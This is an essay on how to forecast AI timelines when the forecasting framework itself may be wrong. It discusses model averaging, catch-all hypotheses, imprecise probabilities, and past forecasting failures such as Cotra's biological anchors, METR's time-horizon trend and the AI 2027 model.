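The data nearly eliminated the model with no temperature effect, which some of the people involved in the launch decision had favoured. They barely distinguished the other five, whose predictions are almost identical at the temperatures of earlier flights and differ only at colder ones. The averaged probability of erosion was 88%, the same as in an earlier analysis that used only the second curve, but the 90% range was wider, at 33% to 100% instead of 50% to 100%.

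Here the averaging worked reasonably well, because every plausible model implied an unacceptable risk. Draper also had knowledge from outside the data, since engineers had strong reasons, based on how rubber behaves, to expect more failures as the temperature fell. Timeline forecasters have no equally well-understood mechanism for predicting how research will progress once AI does most of the work. Their models could fit the record equally well and give dates decades apart, and the weights would then mostly reflect the priors.

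### The catch-all hypothesis

A forecaster can try to make the list of models complete by adding the hypothesis that none of them is right. The statistician G. A. Barnard raised the need for something like this with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962. A blog reprinted his remarks as *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Probabilities must add up to one over all the possibilities, and Barnard thought it "just not true" that anyone can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

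Adding the catch-all is easy, but applying Bayes' theorem then requires knowing how probable the data would be if the catch-all were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example, in which a doctor's list of possible causes ends with an undiscovered disease. Nobody knows how often such a disease causes a fever, though doctors do know this for measles.

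Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, explain the problem more formally. They define a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to possible data. The catch-all is the set of all the other ways to assign probabilities, including some that make the observed data certain and some that make them impossible. Its likelihood could be any number from 0 to 1, depending on how the members are weighted, and the catch-all has no theory to supply the weights.

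The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that people should include a catch-all hypothesis but give it no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this into "open-minded Bayesianism". In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in the equations as symbols without values. The "silent" version omits these symbols and makes every probability explicitly conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for everyday use and the vocal version when someone proposes a new hypothesis.

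Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen contaminates 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this result is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2^5, or about 3 in 10,000, if it is careless. If she started with equal priors, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless, assuming those are the only two possibilities.

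But five positives were very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so she considers a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated and always come out positive, which would give the five positives a probability of 1. She takes this hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it the same prior as the other two, and finds it 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen.

The averaging formula would never have led to this discovery, because its weights depend only on how the listed models compare with one another. Two models that give the data probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 get the same weights as two that give 0.0003 and 0.0001, but the second pair ought to worry the forecaster. The AI Futures Project was in a milder version of the inspector's position when it inferred a speed-up at Anthropic that its model had given a very low probability. A forecaster who averages models should therefore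 also check how much probability the best one gave the data.

Open-minded Bayesianism gains flexibility by giving up absolute probabilities. The inspector can still say that contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, because the unknown terms cancel when she divides the probability of one listed hypothesis by that of another. She can't say how probable either is, a limit that Wenmackers and Romeijn accept. A forecaster who has to state the chance of a milestone by 2035 needs an absolute probability, which depends on how much probability the catch-all gets.

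The philosopher John Earman worried that if every new theory takes its prior from the catch-all, later theories will have to start with smaller and smaller priors. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this can't happen if the catch-all's prior has no definite value. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, find it unclear what such a prior means, or how to subtract a definite number from it.

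Sterkenburg and de Heide also prove that the open-minded versions lose a guarantee of ordinary Bayesianism, which is that a Bayesian's predictions almost certainly converge on the truth if the true hypothesis is on the Bayesian's list. An open-minded Bayesian can miss the truth even after adding it to the list, because people may keep proposing false hypotheses fitted to past data, each of which looks better than the truth for a while. Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no credit for data that came before it.

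This rule makes sense in a field where modellers can always fit another curve to the same benchmark scores. It would be too strict for the inspector, because her five positive tests do suggest that the strips are contaminated. She would have to test a strip on something she knew was clean, though she should probably do that anyway.

### Two trends and a catch-all

In an invented timeline example, a forecaster considers two hypotheses about AI's progress on long tasks, that it follows an exponential trend and that it follows a faster one. The forecaster gives each a prior of 0.45 and leaves 0.10 for the catch-all. For simplicity, each hypothesis gives every new observation the same probability, regardless of earlier ones. That probability is 0.30 for the exponential trend and 0.10 for the faster trend, and the forecaster guesses 0.05 for the catch-all.

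After one observation, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.135, 0.045 and 0.005. Dividing each by their sum, 0.185, gives the weights.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood per observation | Weight after one observation | Weight after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend | 45% | 0.30 | 73% | 96% |
| Faster than exponential | 45% | 0.10 | 24% | 3.6% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.1% |

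Three observations have reduced the chance that both trends are wrong from 10% to 0.1%. A forecaster who used 0.1% as the framework risk would barely adjust the model's output. This would be a mistake, partly because the probability of 0.05 that the catch-all gave each observation is made up. If that probability had been 0.30, as it was for the exponential trend, the catch-all's weight after three observations would be 18%. The data don't favour either figure. Only the comparison between the two trends, 27 to 1 in favour of the exponential, stays the same whatever the forecaster assumes about the catch-all.

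The other reason is that the data show only that progress has been exponential so far, not whether the trend will last until the milestone. Suppose the forecaster splits the exponential hypothesis into two versions, one in which the trend continues to the milestone (prior 0.30) and one in which it breaks down first (prior 0.15). Both versions give the same probability to every observation made before the breakdown, so the first stays twice as probable as the second however many of these observations come in. After three observations, the forecaster should be 64% confident that the exponential trend will last and 32% confident that it will break down.

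This makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if the exponential trend lasts, 95% if progress is faster than exponential, and 30% under the catch-all. The weights in the table give an average of 80%. If the forecaster also allows for the trend breaking, and puts the chance of the milestone at 30% in that case, the average falls to 64%. All of the difference comes from a prior judgement that one trend in three breaks too soon. Data on the trend so far can't confirm or refute that judgement, but data on how often similar trends have broken could.

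### How forecasters average timelines in practice

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, produced a weighted average of published timelines for transformative AI or AGI from around 2022. Eight staff members judged how likely each of five models was to be essentially accurate in its assumptions and method. Epoch then scaled each person's weights to add up to one and averaged them.

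| Model | Basis of the forecast | Average weight | Arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computation needed to match the brain or evolution | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | Years and effort spent on AI so far without success | 0.28 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Past changes in how fast the world economy grows | 0.16 | 8% |
| Insights-based model | Rate of important discoveries in AI | 0.03 | 8% |
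| Whole brain emulation | Technology for simulating a human brain | 0.03 | 25% |

The weighted average gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2050, with a median of 2089. The weights are priors, since they came from staff judgement and Epoch did not calculate marginal likelihoods. One staff member gave the biological anchors model a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Applying the first person's weights to the table gives about 41% by 2050, and the second's gives about 16%.

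Epoch justified its straight average by the rule behind Bayesian model averaging, which multiplies each model's forecast by the probability that the model's assumptions hold and adds the results. The rule requires that exactly one of the models is right. But the biological anchors and semi-informative priors models use different evidence, and a person could reasonably think that both are sound. And because each person's weights add up to one, the average leaves no probability for all five models being wrong. Ajeya Cotra's original biological anchors report did assign some probability to none of her anchors being right.

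Epoch also averaged five forecasts based on people's judgement, including a survey of AI researchers and forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus. This average gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045. A reader who saw a 20% chance that all five models were wrong, and would use the judgement-based figure in that case, would raise the model-based estimate from 27% to 33%.

For the judgements, Epoch took the geometric mean of the odds, multiplying them together and taking a root. The two methods can give very different answers. The straight average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Epoch treated the two groups differently because the people had already considered everything they knew, whereas each model's forecast depends on its own assumptions. Epoch warned that the combined model forecast is sensitive to the weights, and even more sensitive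 to the method of averaging. The models' milestones also differed, so the average combines forecasts of somewhat different events.

Forecasts have since moved much earlier. In a 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from compute-centric models and prediction markets now fall in the 2030s. They consider how each method's track record should affect its weight, but they do not endorse a particular forecast, and they find that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to judge calibration. The AI Futures Project combines three ways of anchoring its milestone within a single model.

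Sarma and colleagues recommend holding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones and systematically comparing models' predictions with outcomes. Forecasters could then weight models less by judgement and more by measured performance. The results would be most informative about forecasts a year or two ahead, and the weights for a milestone ten years away would still rest largely on priors.

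## Leaving unknown failure without a precise probability

The two-case formula needs a fallback estimate for when the framework is wrong, but the right estimate depends on how the framework fails. A milestone could arrive years earlier than a timeline model predicts if a new kind of algorithm needs far less computing power than the model assumes, or decades later if growth in compute stalls. A forecaster who can list such failures can average over them, but some climate scientists and philosophers think that no single number can represent the failures nobody has thought of. They would judge the model using considerations outside it and plan for a range of outcomes.

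### Model-land

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes an imaginary world, model-land, in which modellers test simulations only against other simulations and know every flaw in them. People reason as if they lived there when they treat the share of simulation runs in which something happens as its probability in the real world. Thompson and Smith call an important event a "Big Surprise" if the model cannot produce it. No run contains such an event, so its probability inside the model is zero.

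Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, many central banks and academics used models of the economy with no financial sector, which may have made a banking collapse impossible in their simulations. Economists can add a financial sector afterwards, but Thompson and Smith argue that patching a model after each surprise doesn't justify confidence in its next forecast.

Thompson and Smith also think that small errors in a model's equations are worse than small errors in its data. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny mistake about today's conditions can grow into a large mistake about next week's, which is called the butterfly effect. Forecasters deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points. But if the equations are slightly wrong, all the runs can drift away from reality together, which Thompson and Smith call the hawkmoth effect. They see no clear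 way to spread probability over all possible equations, as statisticians do over the possible values of a number, and they doubt that a collection of imperfect models amounts to a probability distribution at all.

Timeline models are mostly smooth growth curves, so the hawkmoth effect probably matters little to them. Changing the equation can still move their forecast dates by decades, as Kwa found when he varied the parameter that determines whether progress is exponential or faster.

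How a forecaster can get out of model-land depends on the task. Thompson and Smith call a task "weather-like" if the same model makes hundreds of forecasts and people soon see the outcomes, which show how far ahead the model is useful. Today's weather models can simulate a date a year away, but past temperatures for that time of year are a better guide. In a "climate-like" task, there may be only one outcome, and it may come long after modellers have replaced the model. Forecasting next quarter's benchmark scores is close to weather-like, but forecasting the Automated Coder is climate-like, because it will arrive only once and the AI Futures Project revises its model every few months.

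For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith want experts to judge how the model relates to reality, based partly on how well it reproduces the past. They say modellers should then publish the forecast together with its known limits and the probability of a Big Surprise. They point out that a modeller who publishes raw output has already judged the model's structure to be perfect.

Under this proposal, experts still have to say how likely the outcome is to fall outside the model's range, so it is less radical than refusing to quantify unknown failure. It requires less than the two-case formula does, though, because they can leave open where outside that range it would fall.

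### How the IPCC relabelled its models' range

Thompson and Smith's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of its 2013 Fifth Assessment Report, collected projections from dozens of climate models. Under the highest-emissions scenario, the models' average projection was 3.7°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100, with a 5–95% range of 2.6°C to 4.8°C. Taken at face value, that range has a 90% chance of containing the real figure. The IPCC calls probabilities of at least 90% "very likely", but it called this range only "likely", which means at least 66%.

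The IPCC had two main reasons for calling the models' 5–95% range of temperature projections only "likely". First, the collection of models was not designed to cover the full uncertainty, so the spread between them could not be used directly as a range for the real climate. Second, the IPCC could check the models' transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Differences in this response largely explain why the models' temperature projections differ. Evidence that included the warming already observed gave the response a likely range of 1.0°C to 2.5°C, about the same as the models' 5–95% range for it, so the scientists gave the temperature range the same label.

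Thompson and Smith read this as a chance of about two in three that the real temperature will fall inside the range. That is the lowest figure the label "likely" allows, since it covers 66% to 100%, and the IPCC described its ranges as an expert assessment that is "not probabilistic". If the figure is 66%, the chance of an outcome outside the range rises from 10% to 34%. In the two-case formula, that implies a framework risk of at least 27%, because bringing 90% down to 66% requires that much risk even if broken models always miss.

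The chapter applied this reading only to global average temperature. In its summary for policymakers, the IPCC treated sea level the same way and also left part of the risk without a probability. The likely rise under the highest-emissions scenario was 0.45 to 0.82 metres by 2081–2100, but a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the sea floor could push it well above that. The IPCC found too little evidence to give probabilities for specific levels above the likely range, but it had medium confidence that a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century. A planner can use that limit without knowing how likely a collapse is.

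A timeline forecaster could copy the IPCC's relabelling and call a model's 80% range a 55% range. But the IPCC could choose its label by comparing the models with evidence about a single quantity that drives their results. Timeline forecasters have no equally well-measured quantity, so their choice of 55% would rest much more on judgement.

### Sets of probabilities

People who reject a single probability can describe their beliefs with a set of probability functions, one for each precise view they cannot rule out. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise credences, and Bas van Fraassen named the set a person's representor. Chandler, writing about whether imprecise credences are rational, reports that such models have spread from philosophy to fields such as statistics, engineering and economics.

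Suppose a timeline model gives an 80% chance of a milestone by 2035, the framework risk is 0.3, and the forecaster has no good reason to prefer one fallback probability between 10% and 60% over another. The formula then gives forecasts from 59% to 74%. If the framework risk could also be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the range widens to 45–78%.

On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, someone with imprecise credences learns by updating every probability in their set with Bayes' theorem. Oddly, evidence that raises every probability in the set can also widen its range. If the set runs from 1% to 50%, evidence that multiplies the odds by ten moves the range to between 9% and 91%.

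A range has a drawback when someone has to make a decision. Suppose a funder using the 59–74% range can support one of four projects. The table shows how much good each would do, in invented units.

| Project | Value if the milestone arrives by 2035 | Value if it arrives later | Expected value at 59% | Expected value at 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 8 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Weaker quick | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
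| Slow | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Steady | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The funder can reject the weaker quick project because it does half a unit less good than the quick one whatever happens. A funder who compared only the projects' ranges would miss this, because the weaker project's range of 5.0 to 5.9 overlaps the quick project's range of 5.5 to 6.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that the highest and lowest values leave out part of what a person believes. For example, people can know that they lift less than a bodybuilder without having a precise estimate of how much either can lift.

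The quick and slow projects have no such ranking, because the quick one is better if the fallback is above about 36%, the slow one is better if it is below, and the set contains fallbacks on both sides. Bradley discusses decision rules for such cases in a thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty. Isaac Levi's rule permits only options that are best for at least one member of the set, which leaves the quick and slow projects. Peter Walley favoured a rule that excludes an option only if a single alternative is better for every member. This rule also permits the steady project, which is never the best but has the highest worst case. Bradley's conclusions about using these methods for climate decisions are "largely negative", because choosing under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

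### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The set in this example covers only the fallbacks that the forecaster can imagine. Philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility "awareness growth". On one account, a person who discovers a new possibility should shift some probability to it from the old ones while keeping the ratios between the old ones unchanged. The food inspector in the last section reasoned this way when she thought of contaminated test strips, since she kept a careless kitchen just as probable relative to a careful one.

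In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. In one of their examples, your partner tells you she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that the two are planning a surprise party for you, which you had not thought of and which would explain the visit. An affair should now seem less likely relative to the two simply being good friends, although you had considered both possibilities from the start.

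The same could happen to a timeline forecaster. Suppose high benchmark scores have persuaded them that AI progress is faster than exponential, and they then realize that the test questions may have leaked into the training data. A leak would explain the scores, so the forecaster should move back towards the ordinary exponential trend. A possibility missing from the forecaster's list of models can therefore change how the listed models rank against each other. Open-minded Bayesianism does not allow for this, even though the probabilities it gives the listed models are only relative.

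Anthony DiGiovanni drew a stronger conclusion in his 2025 essay series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. He wrote for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and count everyone's welfare equally, however distant in space or time. He argued that they cannot conceive of some outcomes at all and understand others only coarsely. For example, "Misaligned AI takes over" covers futures of enormously different value.

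DiGiovanni argues against assuming that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out. He says people tend to come up with the hypotheses that interest them or that circulate among their colleagues, so their list is probably a biased sample. They don't know which way it is biased on balance, and he thinks this ignorance does not entitle them to assume no bias.

He illustrates this with rough guesses about research on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy. With one plausible set of values, the research does good overall. If he cuts the assumed value of a future shaped by benevolent humans from 2.0 to 0.2 (the other futures range from −0.5 to 1.5), the research does harm. He sees no principled way to choose between these estimates, or to average them. He calls one strategy better than another only if it does better on every reasonable estimate, and he concludes that concern for total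 welfare gives no reason to prefer any strategy to another.

DiGiovanni's argument provoked enough disagreement that Tremlett and Aldred (2026) organized an essay competition for replies, with $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry. One entry they published focuses on his step from saying that people should not assign precise values to saying that they should not make a best guess about which action is better. The first claim is much less controversial than the second, and his conclusion needs both.

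Most of DiGiovanni's argument does not carry over to forecasting a date. He exempts familiar, local goals, where unknown factors seldom change the answer, and total welfare across the whole future is very far from those. The chance of a milestone by 2035, by contrast, must lie between 0% and 100%, so if the framework has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, allowing for that case can move the forecast by at most 30 percentage points. His warning about bias does carry over, because the failures that timeline forecasters discuss are the ones that people who spend their time on AI trends think of.

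### Having to choose anyway

A Bayesian can object that the funder will still spend the money on something. Anyone who picks the quick project acts as if the fallback were above 36%, so they might as well say so and let others criticize the figure. The ends of a range are also arbitrary, since a forecaster who cannot justify a fallback of 30% will find it no easier to justify limits of exactly 10% and 60%.

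Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, makes the related complaint that people now frequently use the phrase "deep uncertainty" to prevent anyone from putting numbers on uncertainty. He says that the economist Frank Knight, to whom people often trace the idea, simply meant subjective probability and hoped for a scientific way to measure it. Thompson and Smith agree with Cooke here, since they recommend formal procedures for eliciting probabilities from experts and cite his earlier work on them.

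Adam Elga argues that imprecise credences lead to bad choices. In his example, Sally's credence in some claim ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers her a bet that loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and straight afterwards offers a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Taking both would earn her $5 for certain. But each bet on its own has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, so she may turn down both and get nothing. Someone with a single precise credence would always want at least one of them.

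Sally could adopt a rule against refusing the second bet after refusing the first. But then whether she has to accept the second bet would depend on her earlier refusal, which does not affect what that bet pays. Bradley and Steele reply in a 2014 paper that Elga asks too much of rational people, who do not always have to avoid a series of choices that looks bad in retrospect.

Elga's problem seems manageable for a funder, who can usually consider several grants together and notice that a pair of them guarantees a gain. A forecaster can also easily give the Bayesian a number without pretending to precision, by publishing 65% as a best guess along with the 59–74% range and the fallbacks behind it. A reader deciding between the quick and slow projects then knows that the choice depends on the fallback, which 65% alone would not have shown. If a project is worthwhile unless the chance of the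 milestone is below 40%, every probability in the range supports it, so the dispute doesn't affect the decision.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Planners often don't need to agree on probabilities to reduce a danger. Smith and Stern (2011) argue that policy-makers benefit from learning how to shift risks towards less dangerous outcomes, even when the probabilities remain uncertain. For example, cutting emissions lowers the chance of severe warming, whatever that chance is now.

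AI timelines are harder to plan for, because what helps if AI arrives early may differ from what helps if it arrives late. In 2026 Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

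Ord's main argument is that informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI systems resembling a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord thinks a person with a narrow range must consider it very unlikely that some equally informed people see things more clearly, though this happens about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no one is well placed to judge all of their evidence. He adds that most individual forecasters, including some famous for short timelines, have wide ranges themselves.

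This is a good argument against a narrow forecast, but it gives less guidance on where the middle of a broad one should be. Amodei and Erdil also defined what they were forecasting differently, which explains part of the gap between their dates. Ord's forecast is still a single distribution, so it can be used to rank every pair of options, as a Bayesian would want. Someone with imprecise credences could ask why its far end should be 100 years rather than 60.

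Ord warns against two mistakes he expects governments to make. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to assume whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but crude measures. He wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for an early arrival.

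Ord worries that people who already work on AI risk may have bet on transformative AI arriving early. If it comes in 2035, different companies and politicians may be in charge, and China may have built a strong chip industry in response to export controls. Plans that depend on today's conditions would then fail, and people whose warnings are remembered as false alarms could have lost influence. Slow projects, such as founding a research field, would also have time to produce results. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late therefore removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for timelines.

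One reply to Ord accepted much of this, including the broad range, but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. The writer thought that work aimed at an early arrival has more leverage because few people are doing it, an early arrival is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. Such work would also remain useful if AI came later, whereas work designed for a late arrival would be less useful if AI came early. The writer put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They granted that long timelines might offer more leverage to people trying to make a good future better rather than prevent a disaster.

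Another reader responded to this reply, doubting that a focus on short timelines does little harm. AI companies, this reader argued, justify pushing the technology forward by saying that it is coming soon anyway and that careful people should build it first. A third reader, responding to Ord, agreed that timelines should be broad but did not agree that people who work on AI risk are already preparing well for an early arrival. This reader thought that shorter timelines make researchers less likely to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so more of the effort should go into slowing AI down.

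The probabilities matter less to this dispute than they seem to. Ord's 1 in 5 and the reply's 1 in 2 both cover the next five years, though for different milestones. At 1 in 5, a project aimed at an early arrival is the better choice if the extra good it does when AI comes early is more than four times the good it gives up when AI comes late. At 1 in 2, the extra good only has to be larger than the good given up. Someone who thinks the ratio is ten should therefore choose the early project on either forecast, and someone who thinks it is below one should reject it on both. The forecasts lead to different choices only for people who put the ratio between one and four, and they would do better to work out what their own skills could achieve in five years than to refine their timelines.

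## How often forecasting frameworks have failed

A forecaster can estimate framework risk from how often similar arguments and models have proved wrong. Published error rates range from under one in ten thousand to nearly nine in ten, mostly because they measure different things.

### Error rates in science and engineering

Ord and colleagues began with the retraction rate for journals covered by MEDLINE, a large biomedical database, which was about 6 papers in every 100,000. Leading journals get far more scrutiny than the rest. Under a statistical model, the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal were scrutinized as closely. Journals retract a paper only when someone notices a serious flaw, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

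Studies that count smaller mistakes find much higher error rates. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Most of these errors probably don't change a paper's conclusion. Auditors found errors in about 88% of the real-world spreadsheets they checked, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors changed a decision.

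Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues inferred that a risk analyst might plausibly make a mistake in one in a thousand simple calculations. The first AI 2027 timeline model, discussed below, had about 300 lines of code and contained a bug. If each line had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 26%.

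Other researchers have checked whether the truth fell inside the ranges that experts published. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1986 that the accepted values of physical constants lay outside physicists' ranges much more often than they should have. In 1941, for example, a leading review put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The real figure is about 299,792, a difference of about four times the stated error. In 1994 Alexander Shlyakhter and colleagues compared American energy projections with what happened, and found that large misses were far more common than a bell curve would imply.

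These two studies are the closest to what a timeline forecaster needs, because they compare whole forecasts with outcomes. But a range can miss because the theory was wrong, which is framework risk, or because someone made the range too narrow, which isn't. To tell the two apart, a forecaster can ask whether the framework would have given a good answer with the right inputs. If so, the inputs were at fault. If no inputs would have helped, or the code miscalculated, the framework failed.

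### Cotra and Davidson

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, the model Epoch AI's staff weighted most heavily, projected that there would be enough effective compute for AGI in the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

According to Scott Alexander's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's and Davidson's models both assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. John Crox checked this against Epoch AI's data in 2025 and found that it had grown 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson had roughly predicted the growth in spending and the fall in computing prices. Their largest error was assuming that algorithmic progress would be 30% a year, when it was about 200%.

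Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study of image-recognition models. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, halved every 16 months, which is about a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought that simple benchmarks would exaggerate progress on harder problems. Later research found that they understated it, because researchers had already made the easy gains on AlexNet's task, while frontier AI still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

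Alexander says the models had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold increase. Starting from 2020, that takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's full model, it gave a date of 2030.

By the test above, both models had wrong inputs in a framework that otherwise held up. Eliezer Yudkowsky had distrusted the whole method, partly because he expected a paradigm change to make the calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such change has happened and that progress has followed compute, as Cotra assumed. But the date of 2030 matches what people now expect, and the actual outcome is still unknown.

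Readers who used the models' ranges would still have been badly surprised, because Cotra's range gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Cotra's model for using a single fixed value instead of a distribution for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out that such a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress.

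### The MATH benchmark

People who forecast without an explicit model have made errors just as large. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The top model at the time scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50% in June 2022, about three years ahead of their forecast.

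These forecasters relied on judgement rather than a framework, but their record matters for the two-case formula because people who give up on a broken model usually fall back on judgement too. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, but progress is sometimes slower than forecast. In one survey, the median respondent expected AI to solve 88% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 81%.

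### METR's trend

In March 2025, METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. A simple extrapolation suggested it would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR warned that the trend could change and that the tasks might not represent real work.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), human contractors needed eight hours or less for most of the tasks behind that first estimate. METR therefore released version 1.1 of its test, which added long tasks and removed some flawed ones. A commentary on the change, *METR Time Horizons*, reported that estimated growth had risen from about 3-fold a year to about 10-fold. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of spending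 on compute.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, still 10-fold growth a year. Public models had reached about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling time they would pass 167 hours around September 2027, about nine months before the earliest date in the original extrapolation.

Some of the change could come from how METR measures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a penalty term that kept the fitting procedure from finding the best-fitting values until METR corrected the mistake in March 2026. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier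 than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in ability could greatly lengthen the time horizon of a model in the 2-to-30-minute range.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems robust to errors in estimates of how long people take on each task. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertain or guessed completion times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short, but at today's pace an error of that size would shift the date of reaching a given horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

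Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability began rising faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So most of METR's miss probably came from a real change in the trend. A line with one fixed growth rate can't describe both periods, so the fault was in the model's structure, although a modeller could have allowed for the change by letting the rate vary. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be less general than its figures suggest, because the benchmarks mostly cover programming and mathematics.

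The trend may also be accurate but inadequate for the question. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared it with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, METR's trend implied time horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If these figures measure the same ability, a forecaster could predict METR's next chart correctly and still expect automated research much too early.

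### The AI 2027 model and its replacement

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. An accompanying timeline model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do a research engineer's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend until the time horizon reached a chosen threshold. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to an exponential trend and to a faster one in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

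A computational physicist who studied the code later that year objected most strongly to the faster curve. The first doubling took 4.5 months, so the time needed for infinitely many doublings was

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting point and the threshold. The critic calculated that even if AI started with a horizon of one nanosecond and needed a horizon of a trillion years, it would get there before the end of 2029. The forecasters also gave the 10% no range, although it was one of the most influential values in the model, so their simulation could not show how much its results depended on it.

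One argument for the faster curve was evidence against it. The forecasters noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But if companies held earlier models longer before release, the models were trained further apart than their release dates suggest, so correcting for this would make recent growth look less steep. The critic also found that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code.

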